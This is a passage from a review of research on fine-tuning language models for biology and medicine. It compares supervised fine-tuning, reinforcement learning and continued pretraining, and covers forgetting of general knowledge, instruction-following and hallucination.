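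On the RNA task, accuracy was about 30 points lower on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. Accuracy on unfamiliar cases fell by only 3 to 7 points from its peak, except that Gemma's accuracy on the RNA task levelled off without falling. After 32 passes through the training data, every model still did far better on unfamiliar cases than before training. The paper's discussion mentions a fall of roughly 18 points on RNA, which does not match these figures. Accuracy peaked later on familiar cases than on unfamiliar ones in only four of the six rows.

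Fresh examples were a safer use of computing than repeated passes. With a single pass over the protein data, increasing the number of examples from 4,000 to 20,000 raised the 1.7B model's out-of-domain score from 12.2 to 22.2 and the 4B model's from 23.7 to 30.8. Most of the gain came by 12,000 examples, and the scores then levelled off but did not collapse.

### Why models over-specialise

The SFT loss counts every token of the training answer. On the DNA task, each answer includes an explanation of about 300 words written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the disease name may be only three words long. Most of the loss therefore measures how closely the model reproduces Claude's wording. In early passes, the model learns things that many examples share, such as the expected type of answer and how a mutation can disturb a pathway. Once it predicts those parts well, they produce only small updates,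 and what remains to be learned is mostly specific to single examples. The model can lower the remaining loss by linking a particular gene to a particular disease, which doesn't help with a network that wasn't in its training data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) differs in two ways that could counter this. First, the model writes its own reasoning and is scored mainly on its final answer, so any reasoning that reaches the right disease is rewarded, and copying one teacher's phrasing adds nothing to the score. Second, RL weights each answer by how far its score lies from the average for a group of answers to the same question. The model writes eight answers to a DNA question, and if all eight are correct, every weight is zero and the question stops changing the model, whereas SFT would keep fitting the wording of the answer. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the changes further.

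RL can still reward shortcuts, because the scoring program checks only the final answer and not the reasoning.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The team began RL from its strongest SFT models and ran it for up to sixteen passes. Out-of-domain accuracy on DNA rose from 72.5 to 81.5 per cent for the 1.7B model and from 75.5 to 83.8 for the 4B model, although the paper's text gives a gain of only about 5 points. On the RNA task, the 1.7B model's score rose from 54.7 to 68.9 and the 4B model's from 62.7 to 74.5. However, the 1.7B model's in-domain accuracy on the RNA task fell from 87.5 to 78.5.

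Part of the RNA gain seems to come from better-formed answers. Fesser and colleagues found that after SFT, only 79.1 per cent of the smaller model's out-of-domain answers contained a final answer that the scoring program could read. After one pass of RL, all of them did. If only readable answers can count as correct, 69 per cent of the SFT model's readable answers were correct (54.7 out of 79.1), which is the same as the model's accuracy after sixteen passes of RL. The unreadable answers may have been to harder questions, so RL may still have taught the model some biology, but better formatting could account for nearly all of this gain.

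The protein results need similar caution. The paper's text reports that the 4B model gained roughly 8 points between the first and the best RL checkpoint, but the table shows its out-of-domain score rising from 68.2 to 95.6. Its best score after SFT alone was 36.4. A jump that large within one pass suggests that the model learned to list functions in the form that the score counts. RL used that kind of score as its reward, and the sample prompt in the paper already lists likely functions.

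The team also repeated the RNA experiment, holding out three kinds of immune cell instead of a disease. The 1.7B model's accuracy on the held-out cells fell from 60.8 per cent after one pass of SFT to 39.2 after four, then rose to 95.1 after eight passes of RL. This agrees with the main result on RL. But the same model scored only 73.3 on familiar cell types, so the 102 out-of-domain questions were probably easier, even though the held-out cell types were missing from training.

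### What continued pretraining adds

The team also tried continued pretraining (CPT) before the other stages, using 200,000 biology documents from the web. It truncated each document to 1,024 tokens, so the total was at most 205 million tokens, about 2 per cent of what the Fraunhofer team used for its German medical models. The table shows out-of-domain accuracy after each combination of stages.

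| Task and model size | SFT | SFT, then RL | CPT, then SFT | CPT, SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 1.7B | 72.4 | 89.3 | 93.5 | 95.9 |
| DNA, 4B | 75.3 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 97.0 |
| RNA, 1.7B | 56.9 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 75.4 |
| RNA, 4B | 58.8 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 76.5 |

Out of domain, CPT added 14 to 21 points to models that had only SFT and 2 to 7 points to models that also had RL. Fesser and colleagues write that CPT helps most after RL, but these results suggest the opposite. A single pass over general biology text improved scores on unfamiliar cases about as much as RL did.

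The team thinks CPT helps because it teaches the language of biology first, which frees the later stages to learn the task. A simpler possibility is that the documents contained some of the answers. A page stating that SOD1 mutations cause amyotrophic lateral sclerosis would help with a held-out SOD1 pathway, and the team did not filter out text that overlapped with its tests. This would still be useful in practice, but the gain would come from knowing more rather than from reasoning better about the unknown. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained a three-billion-weight model on patient records, reports that RL works poorly when the model lacks essential knowledge of the field. That fits the idea that some of CPT's benefit is added knowledge.

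The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the table lists 89.3 for the smaller DNA model after SFT and RL, while the experiment on RL passes has 81.5 under the same label.

### Dividing a fixed budget

In another experiment, the team trained for eight passes in total and varied how many used SFT before switching to RL. Out-of-domain accuracy was highest with one to three passes of SFT, in both tasks and both models tested.

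| Task and model | Eight of RL | Best mixture (SFT + RL) | Eight of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, Qwen3 1.7B | 61.8 | 78.1 (3 + 5) | 71.3 |
| DNA, Gemma 4 E2B | 68.5 | 79.6 (2 + 6) | 67.6 |
| RNA, Qwen3 1.7B | 66.2 | 77.7 (1 + 7) | 56.8 |
| RNA, Gemma 4 E2B | 68.3 | 74.8 (3 + 5) | 57.6 |

RL alone did poorly on DNA, probably because a model that seldom produces a correct, well-formed answer gives RL little to reinforce. A pass of RL takes much more computing time than a pass of SFT, since the model has to write several answers to every question. The experiment therefore shows the best way to divide passes between SFT and RL, not the best way to divide computing time. The two stages also worked best with different amounts of trainable capacity. On the RNA task, SFT gave its best in-domain results with a LoRA rank of 256, while RL did best with a rank of only 16.

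The advice to use brief SFT and longer RL is based on limited evidence. The models have between 1.7 and about 4 billion weights, far fewer than current frontier models. Each task has one main out-of-domain set, covering a single held-out disease for RNA and two species for proteins, and each protein result comes from one training run. The team graded only final answers, so it could not tell whether a model reasoned about the biology or used a shortcut that happened to work.

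### Medical exams

Medical question answering shows a similar contrast between SFT and RL, although "out-of-domain" there usually means a different exam. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft trained a three-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on 10,178 questions from the MedQA exam. Ten passes of SFT and RL gave similar scores on MedQA, but RL scored about 8 points higher on 818 health questions from another test, MMLU-Pro. The researchers suggest that the SFT model had learned shortcuts. However, it could only output a letter, while the RL model wrote out its reasoning first, so the comparison also measures the value of reasoning. The RL model took shortcuts too, sometimes stating the answer first and justifying it afterwards.

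*Med-R³* (2025) compared SFT with two RL methods that train a model to search for information. SFT scored 0.6 and 5.4 points lower than the RL methods on familiar medical tests, and 9 and 10 points lower on the medical part of MMLU. *Med-U1* (2025) reports that RL led by about 19 points, but only in selected subjects such as college medicine and medical genetics.

Gains from SFT can also transfer to new questions when the training is brief and uses worked reasoning. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) trained two eight-billion-weight models for three passes on 34,293 worked explanations in English, Italian and Spanish. Their scores on an out-of-domain test rose by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 1.8 points from placing worked examples in the prompt. This is consistent with the early part of the Harvard curves, where a few passes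 of SFT also help with unfamiliar cases.

### Balanced Fine-Tuning and unseen cell lines

Changing the SFT loss can also improve results on unfamiliar cases. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning*, start from the observation that a model finds some tokens hard to predict only because several wordings would do, and others because it lacks the knowledge. In papers from PubMed Central, biomedical terms made up 12.5 per cent of scattered hard tokens and 60.9 per cent of those in long runs.

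Balanced Fine-Tuning (BFT) therefore weights each token's loss by

weight = min(1, c / C)

where c is the probability that the model gives the correct token and C is the average of that probability over a window of 256 tokens around it. A token with c = 0.10 gets a weight of 0.115 in an easy passage where C is 0.87, but 0.50 in a difficult passage where C is 0.20. Ordinary SFT would give it a weight of 1 in both. BFT also gives more weight to whole examples that contain a difficult passage.

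The team fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on questions and answers made from gene summaries and health conversations, then asked it whether a drug would raise, lower or leave unchanged the activity of a gene in five cancer cell lines. The training data contained no such experiments, so the test measures whether knowledge from text carries over to a new task. Accuracy was 40 per cent before fine-tuning, 56 after SFT and 70 after BFT. Across three random seeds, the worst BFT run scored 10 points above the best SFT run.

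As in the Harvard study, moderate SFT helped with unfamiliar cases and the starting model mattered for RL, but the effect of the RL itself was different. Tang and colleagues ran one pass of RL on 45 other cell lines, which raised the BFT model's score from 70 to 74 per cent but lowered the SFT model's from 56 to 49. The length of the RL stage may explain some of the difference between the studies. In the Harvard study's DNA and RNA experiments, all four Qwen models also got slightly worse on unfamiliar cases after the first pass of RL, and the gains appeared from the second pass. But the BFT model improved within a single pass, and a search over nine RL settings still left the SFT model at 52 per cent, below the 56 it scored before RL.

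In another project, *PertMind*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights one pass of BFT-weighted SFT on its own best answers, then a longer stage of RL that rewarded correct predictions of results from a large atlas of drug experiments. They report better predictions in the same five cell lines, all absent from training. The two projects share an author, so this is not independent confirmation. The test is also not entirely unfamiliar, because its drugs and genes can appear in the training data, and the prompt may include the measured effect of the same drug on the same gene in another cell line.

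*Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation* (2026) tests more directly how much performance RL-trained models lose on an unseen cell line. A model trained on three lines scored 0.608 on the fourth, compared with 0.617 for a model trained on all four. The difference is within the margin of error.

Accuracy figures for unseen cells also need a baseline. In *SynthPert*, Phillips, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on explanations that a stronger model had written for known experimental outcomes. They reported 87 per cent accuracy on a cell type the model had not trained on. Across their benchmark, about 86 per cent of gene measurements show no change, so a model that always answered "no change" would score nearly as high if that cell type is typical.

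## How much general knowledge and skill is lost?

Training a model on biology may make it worse at history, arithmetic or everyday inference. Estimates of this loss range from almost nothing to tens of points. Losses are mostly modest after training on large bodies of text but can be severe after training on a narrow set of facts or tasks. The estimates also differ partly because researchers measure the loss in different ways, and an average score can stay the same even when the model gets many questions wrong that it used to get right.

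### Counting items instead of averages

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 256 questions from the MedQA medical exam, then gave it four unrelated tests of science, arithmetic and everyday reasoning, with 512 questions each. The average score rose by only 0.05 percentage points, but the model's answers to 3.56 per cent of all the questions went from right to wrong, and its answers to another 3.61 per cent went from wrong to right.

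Someone who needs one of the lost answers gains nothing from the new ones. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, make the point with US presidents: knowing one does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare the model's answers question by question. For a test of N questions,

forgetting: F = (questions right before training and wrong after) / N

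backward transfer: BT = (questions wrong before training and right after) / N

The change in accuracy is BT − F, so two large numbers can cancel out.

On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are luck. A model that guesses at random on questions with two options will be right the first time and wrong the second time on a quarter of them, although it knew nothing to begin with. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the k options. With four options, one guess in four is right, so for every three wrong answers there should be one lucky one. In general, the share of lucky answers is (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1), where a_pre is the accuracy before training. Multiplying this by the error rate after training gives the forgetting expected from luck alone:

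F_chance = ((1 − a_pre)/(k − 1)) × (1 − a_post)

The corrected figure is F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative. The correction for backward transfer comes to the same number.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 per cent and the model gains no new answers. Raw forgetting is then 10 per cent. The share of questions answered correctly by luck before training was 0.20/3 = 0.067. Multiplying this by the error rate after training, 0.30, gives 0.02, so corrected forgetting is 8 per cent. The paper gives about 6 per cent, which does not follow from its formula. Excluding lucky guesses, the model knew 73.3 per cent of the answers before training, which is the most it could forget. Harmon and colleagues report this ceiling beside each result.

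The correction probably removes too little. It assumes that a lucky guess is as likely to turn wrong as any other correct answer, but a model that had to guess before training often still has to guess afterwards, and then it is wrong three times in four. Suppose a model with 80 per cent accuracy is unchanged by training and guesses afresh each time. It would show 5 per cent raw forgetting, and the formula would remove only 1.3 points, leaving 3.7 per cent that is noise. Real models tend to repeat their guesses, so the true noise is likely to be lower. INTELLECT-2, a model in the study that Harmon and colleagues say barely changed in training, showed 1.3 per cent forgetting and 1.4 per cent backward transfer, even though it was a strong model that seldom needed to guess. Corrected forgetting of one or two per cent therefore means little, and for a weak model even three or four per cent may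 not mean much.

### Code and maths versions of Qwen2.5

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on twelve public benchmarks covering nearly a hundred subjects. The cases closest to CPT on biomedical text are Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba made by training its general Qwen2.5 models further on very large collections of code and mathematics. The last column of the table gives forgetting as a share of the questions the earlier version could answer without guessing. All other figures are percentages of questions, corrected for guessing.

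| Specialised model | Known before | Forgotten | Gained | Share of known answers forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, 3B | 50.9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 13 |
| Coder, 7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 13 |
| Coder, 14B | 71.8 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 11 |
| Coder, 32B | 74.6 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 9 |
| Math, 7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 21 |

Harmon and colleagues call this low to moderate forgetting with limited backward transfer. Ordinary instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, caused about as much forgetting in the same four sizes of Qwen2.5 (6.7 to 8.5 per cent) but larger gains (8.2 to 11.0 per cent). Nearly every general model in use has been through instruction tuning, so the code models' losses are not unusual in size, but they gained much less elsewhere.

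The paper also concludes that larger models forget slightly less. The raw figures support this only weakly, since forgetting rises from 3B to 14B and then falls at 32B. But larger models start with more correct answers, and the share they lose falls from 13 per cent in the two smallest models to 9 per cent in the largest.

The mathematics model lost far more. On liberal arts questions, which include history, law and philosophy, it forgot 20 per cent and gained 1.6 per cent. On science and technology questions, which include medicine and biology, it forgot 14.4 per cent and gained 3.2 per cent. Even on multiple-choice mathematics questions, which include statistics, formal logic and abstract algebra, it forgot 7.5 per cent and gained 4.3 per cent, so more training on a field doesn't guarantee a better score on every test of it.

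Some of the measured forgetting is a change in how the models answer. Harmon and colleagues gave these models a few worked examples in each prompt to show the expected format. Forgetting looked much larger when they left out the examples and used a chat-style prompt. A code model asked who was president of the United States might respond and then continue with computer code, sometimes with the answer inside the code, where the scoring program could not easily find it. The model might still have the fact, but a user would have to search the output for it. Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure can reflect a failure to retrieve knowledge as well as a loss of it.

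They also tested whether model merging repairs the damage. The simplest version averages each weight of the two models:

merged weight = α × original weight + (1 − α) × specialised weight

Researchers tested merging fine-tuned models with their base models, along with a curved variant of the method, on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and two reasoning models, OpenThinker 7B and OpenThinker3 7B. Adding even a small share of the base model made Qwen2.5-Coder worse. Merged versions of OpenThinker3 often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer. Only OpenThinker improved, by a small amount, and it still failed some questions it had previously answered correctly. These results suggest that merging does not yet reliably reduce forgetting.

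In the Fraunhofer team's German medical models, by contrast, merging restored most of the points lost on maths. Harmon and colleagues suggest that merging failed for them because they merged only two models at a time, while earlier successes often merged eight or more, and because their models' weights had probably moved further apart. The Fraunhofer team also merged only two, so the distance between the weights is the better explanation. Its German corpus was much smaller than the web-scale collections used to train Qwen2.5-Coder. Merging may therefore work better after a modest update than after a thorough respecialisation.

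### BioMamba

Biomedical prose is closer than code or mathematics to the text that general models start from. In *BioMamba*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison on biomedical text with five sizes of Mamba2, from 130 million to 2.7 billion weights. Mamba2 is a type of language model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with every other. They trained the models further on about 520 million tokens, a mixture of 80 per cent PubMed abstracts, 10 per cent general web pages and 10 per cent Wikipedia, and went through it three times.

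The models became better at predicting biomedical text and no worse at predicting web text. In the largest model, perplexity fell from 5.67 to 5.28 on PubMed abstracts and from 10.28 to 8.85 on Wikipedia-style text, but only from 13.99 to 13.87 on web pages. Across all the models, scores on six general tests of reading, everyday inference and school science changed by between −2.1 and +2.4 points, and the average change for each model size was between −0.51 and +0.58 points.

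RoBERTa, by contrast, became much worse at predicting general text after its biomedical training. Several differences in BioMamba's training could explain the gap. A fifth of its text was general, so the models kept training on the kind of text they might otherwise have become worse at predicting. They also trained on about a fourteenth as much text as RoBERTa, though they went through it three times, and the team used very small learning rates, especially for the larger models. The main comparison doesn't include a version trained only on PubMed, so it can't show how much the general text helped prevent this loss.

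The gains were small too. Perplexity on PubMed fell by 7 to 11 per cent in the main evaluation but by only 2 to 4 per cent in a second one in the same paper. A model that has changed little has had little chance to forget, so BioMamba shows that a small update is safe on these tests, but not that a model could gain much more biomedical knowledge without losing more general ability.

### DNA models

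Researchers who fine-tune models on DNA face the same problem, and their results conflict. Many of these results concern Enformer, a DeepMind model that reads a long stretch of DNA and predicts how active its genes and control regions are in many human and mouse cell types. Enformer learned from reference genomes, the standard sequences that biologists use for each species. It is poor at predicting how a gene's activity differs between people, so several groups have fine-tuned it on the genomes of individuals.

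*Improving genomic deep learning models with perturbation data* (2026), a talk at the Biology of Genomes meeting, reported "pervasive catastrophic forgetting" in Enformer's predictions across the genome, but its abstract gives no figures. *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* (Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), the nearest full study of the question, reached a much milder conclusion.

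Rastogi and colleagues fine-tuned Enformer on the genomes of 421 people and the activity of 400 genes in cells grown from their blood. For half of these genes, they tested the model on randomly chosen people left out of training, and the average correlation between predicted and measured activity rose from 0.06 to 0.28. On 670 genes absent from the fine-tuning data, the model matched the original or did slightly worse. On Enformer's original human tasks, it did only slightly worse than before.

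Enformer was also trained on the personal genomes and its original data together, to test whether forgetting explained its failure on new genes. This did not help, so the failure probably had another cause. Freezing most of the network during fine-tuning made little difference to the results, which suggests that training mainly adjusted the last two layers. That would leave most of what Enformer had learned about DNA intact, which fits the small loss.

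The two accounts may be compatible. Forgetting can be pervasive, with many predictions across the genome getting worse, while the average loss stays small. Without the talk's figures, we can't tell whether the researchers found larger losses or described similar ones more strongly.

*Iterative improvement of deep learning models using synthetic regulatory genomics* (2025) describes fine-tuning Enformer on 70 artificial versions of the DNA that controls Sox2, a gene active in mouse stem cells. The fine-tuned model beat the original on all the mouse measurements and was only minimally worse on the human ones. The researchers added a new output layer for the task and left the existing ones alone, which may have protected the old predictions. They also point out that Enformer's last stage of training was on human data, which may have tilted the original model slightly towards human DNA. Some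 of the mouse gains and human losses could therefore come from fine-tuning reversing that tilt.

Repeated updates look more harmful. *Continual Causal Refinement*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, updated DNA models on successive sets of simulated experiments. Its abstract reports "substantial forgetting" when the models trained only on the new data, but again gives no figures. Forgetting is likely because fine-tuning on such data is very narrow training. Experiments that alter DNA yield thousands of measurements at a few locations, while most of the genome has been observed only once, according to the review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026).

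### Why the estimates differ

Harmon and colleagues review ten earlier studies of forgetting in language models and rate the severity found as high in most of them and low in only one. The study rated low, by Fernando and colleagues, found a loss of about 2 points on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, whereas one by Luo and colleagues found a loss of about 10. Harmon and colleagues' own results are towards the mild end, and they attribute the gap to differences between the usual research set-up and how developers train models in practice.

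Research on forgetting typically trains a model on one narrow task after another. *MedCL-Bench* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses a sequence of ten biomedical datasets. Each new stage does not exercise the earlier skills, and the losses can be large even when there is very little to learn. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that a model's score on 100 unrelated questions fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent after it was trained on twenty facts one at a time. The questions tested maths, general knowledge and following a required format.

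Two models in Harmon and colleagues' study suggest that training on narrow data causes more forgetting. Both started from the 7B instruction-following version of Qwen2.5 and trained on a large set of worked reasoning. OpenThinker3, which trained on a mix of subjects, forgot 8.4 per cent of the answers and gained 9.7 per cent. Nemotron Code Reasoning, which trained on programming problems, forgot 17.7 per cent and gained 6.7 per cent. The comparison is only suggestive, because the training sets differ in more than variety and some of the code model's losses came from answers hidden inside Python code, but it agrees with the other evidence that a varied corpus does less damage. A domain corpus such as PubMed falls somewhere in between, because it covers one field but includes many topics and writing tasks.

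Studies also disagree about whether larger models forget less. Luo and colleagues found that forgetting got worse with size in models of up to 7 billion weights. Harmon and colleagues found the opposite in most of their comparisons, with models of up to 32 billion. The clearest case is s1.1, a family of models trained on a small set of reasoning examples, where forgetting fell from 7.7 per cent at 7B to 5.3 at 14B and 3.9 at 32B. Part of the disagreement may come from how forgetting is counted. In the code models, the number of lost answers rose between 3B and 14B while the share of known answers lost fell, so the same data can support either conclusion. In BioMamba, whose largest model has 2.7 billion weights, the changes show no trend with size.

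Training settings can matter more than any of this. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on 1,024 examples from C-STANCE, a task of labelling the stance of Chinese texts, and varied only the learning rate. They then measured accuracy on the four unrelated tests and the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct.

| Learning rate | Change on the new task (points) | Average change on other tests (points) | Correct answers kept (per cent) |
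|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | +12.0 | −0.1 | 97.0 |
| 0.0000003 | +3.3 | −0.7 | 94.7 |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 | −2.0 | 89.6 |
| 0.000003 | +9.7 | −3.0 | 82.2 |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 | −28.0 | 32.9 |

With the same model, data and tests, a researcher could report almost no forgetting or a collapse, depending on the learning rate. The lowest rate was also the best for the new task, so in this case the extra forgetting at higher rates brought no benefit. The gain of 3.3 points in the second row is very uncertain because its two runs gave very different results. In larger updates the best rate may be higher, and a model may have to lose more of its general ability to learn more new material.

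The fourth row also shows that an average can hide many lost answers. The model lost almost 18 per cent of its earlier correct answers, but its average on the other tests fell by only 3 points because new correct answers replaced most of them. BioMamba's results are averages, as are the German general benchmark scores on which the Fraunhofer team's merged models held up, so both could hide similar losses.

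Tests also differ in how they collect answers. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three small instruction-following models on 9,600 questions and short answers about new facts, taken from recent biomedical articles in one experiment and from engineering documents in another. For MMLU, the models did not write answers. Instead, the option to which a model gave the highest probability counted as its choice. Measured this way, general knowledge fell by an average of 0.4 points, and no score changed by more than 3 points.

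Scores fell by an average of 35 points on four tests of following instructions, mathematics, reasoning and programming, in which the models had to write their own answers. In the reasoning test, the share of answers that the scoring program could not read rose from 6 to 45 per cent, so a large part of the drop came from the form of the answers. MMLU alone would have shown almost no forgetting, so the measured loss depended heavily on the choice of test.

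Yue and colleagues scored all six of BioMamba's general tests from probabilities, the method that missed the damage in Shi and colleagues' models. BioMamba's starting models had been trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants, so they had less assistant behaviour to lose. BioMamba's steady scores are therefore good evidence that it kept its knowledge and fluency, but weak evidence about how the same training would affect a model that has to follow instructions.

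## How do instruction-following, reliability and safety change?

People who use a model as an assistant expect it to read documents carefully, keep to the format they ask for, admit when it doesn't know the answer and refuse dangerous requests. Knowledge tests measure little of this, so a medical model can do well on them and still be a worse assistant than the general model it was trained from. Specialised training has often made models worse at following instructions and less likely to admit ignorance. Its effects on calibration and refusals vary more between models.

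### Reading and following instructions

*Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2025) tested how well models can assess the reporting of clinical trials, which medical reviewers do by hand. Each model received a trial abstract and a yes-or-no question from CONSORT, a checklist of what a trial report should state, such as the number of participants in each group. The paper compared the models' answers with experts' judgements on 4,272 pairs of abstract and question. The biomedical models BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM did worse overall than the general models they were adapted from. The best model, the general Mixtral 8x22B, agreed with the experts 85 per cent of the time.

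Laï-king and Paroubek suggest that the task needs little biomedical knowledge, because most of the answers are in the abstract and general models are already good at finding information in a text. This would explain a tie between the biomedical and general models better than a loss for the biomedical ones. The result surprised the researchers, because the biomedical models had trained on very similar articles. Some of the losses may again come from the form of the answers, because an answer counted as wrong if neither "yes" nor "no" was among the model's twenty most probable next tokens.

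These are old models, but a test of newer ones gave similar results. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) used 534 questions from exams in which French medical students critique a published study. The models had the full article and had to pick exactly the right set of options. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, scored 28 per cent against 27 for the original, and a medical version of Qwen2.5 3B scored 11 against 10. The only significant difference favoured a general model, Qwen3 8B, which scored 19 per cent against 13 for the medical model II-Medical-8B. Bonzi and colleagues had expected the specialised models to do better. *BRIDGE* (2025), which compared 95 models on clinical text, also found no general advantage for medical models, although MedGemma 27B came fourteenth, ahead of several larger general models.

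Reading tests mix several abilities, but IFEval isolates instruction-following by using only instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train six general models on about 534,000 medical questions, all answered by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Four of the six lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points on IFEval. Of those four, the 70B and 8B versions of Apertus gained 5.3 and 3.3 points on medical multiple-choice tests, while EuroLLM 9B and Gemma 3 27B had no measurable gain.

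A developer could easily miss this kind of damage. The fine-tuned Gemma scored 56.2 on HealthBench against 55.4 for the original, but slightly less than the original after a correction for its longer answers. Three judge models still preferred its answers, with a win rate of 71 per cent when ties counted as half. In the German experiments, too, ratings of style improved before factual accuracy did. The loss also depends on how developers train the model. MedGemma, which Google built from the same Gemma 3 model, lost only 1.9 points on average across three general tests, including IFEval, while Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' version lost 6.5.

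Medical models that read images have the same weakness. *ClinFusion* (2026) reports that existing medical versions of Alibaba's Qwen vision models follow instructions much less well than the originals. Two versions of one such model, Lingshu, scored 80.4 and 82.6. The ClinFusion model followed instructions about as well as its original.

Two studies seem to contradict these losses, but their tests were narrower. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found that medical fine-tuning generally improved instruction-following, measured by whether a model put its reasoning between the required markers on medical tests. A model can learn that format without getting better at following unfamiliar instructions. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, the German medical models beat their originals on five general benchmarks after continued pretraining (CPT)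 and merging. The paper used these benchmarks to check for lost instruction-following, but they test knowledge and reasoning, so a model could do well on them and still ignore a word limit.

### Training on facts the model does not know

Some researchers think SFT encourages hallucination, meaning fluent but false statements, because every training example pairs a question with a confident answer. If the model doesn't know the fact, it can lower the loss only by producing an answer that nothing else it has learned supports. After thousands of such examples, it may learn to answer any question, whether or not it knows the answer.

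Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that later work builds on. They used PaLM 2-S, a now-obsolete Google model, and simple factual questions, such as who founded an organisation or where a town is. To measure what the model already knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time recording its most probable answer and sixteen randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as "unknown" if all these answers were wrong, as they were for 36 per cent of the questions.

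The team then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and then fell as it learned the rest. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

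K is the share of the training set that is known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is known and the model has learned only that half, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6 per cent. If it also learns the unknown half, predicted accuracy drops to 36.4 per cent, slightly below the starting value of 36.9.

The table shows results from training sets that each contained only one kind of fact. The last two columns cover only test questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly. All figures are percentages.

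| Facts in the training set | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best stopping point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Most probable answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
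| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 training passes over unknown facts alone, the model got almost half of its best-known facts wrong. Training on the natural mixture did far less harm, and stopping early avoided most of the damage in every row. But the model also learns few of the new facts when training stops early, so early stopping doesn't work if the aim is to teach them.

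The model had to answer every question, so this experiment could not separate a habit of guessing from ordinary forgetting. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5 1.5B with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93 per cent and ended at 78, compared with 96 per cent for a model trained only on known facts. Then they taught the model which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers. Both kinds were equally unknown to the model, so if it were learning to guess, both should have done the same harm. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on well-known places by up to 39 points, while the identifiers never lowered it by more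 than 4.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that most of the lost facts come from interference between similar names. This would be a problem in biology, where whole families of genes and drugs have nearly identical names, although the experiment used only places. Facts were also lost with ordinary training data. After SFT on 15,000 general instruction examples, accuracy on well-known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak.

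Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the code numbers of terms in a standard catalogue of symptoms and in the Gene Ontology. SFT raised the share of 800 symptom codes that the model got right from 2.8 to 71.9 per cent in twenty passes through the training data. The learning hardly spread, though. Of 379 Gene Ontology terms whose codes the model couldn't give beforehand and that were left out of training, it got only 5.8 per cent right at any point. Codes it could already give were more likely to go wrong if they were left out of training, but this finding rests on 43 terms.

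### Admitting ignorance

Kaplan and colleagues tested the model on facts that it had once known. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, studied questions that a model should decline to answer. They fine-tuned instruction-following versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on sets of new facts, some invented and some taken from 2025 news. Before fine-tuning, both models could say that they didn't know. Afterwards, people read the models' replies to unanswerable questions and counted those that admitted ignorance.

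After all their weights were trained, neither model ever replied that it did not know the answer, on any of the three sets of facts. With LoRA, the models did so in 0 to 15 per cent of replies. One question asked whose death a named official announced on a day in April 2025. The original Llama replied that it was not aware of any such announcement, while the LoRA-tuned version answered "Ringo Starr's". The correct answer was Pope Francis.

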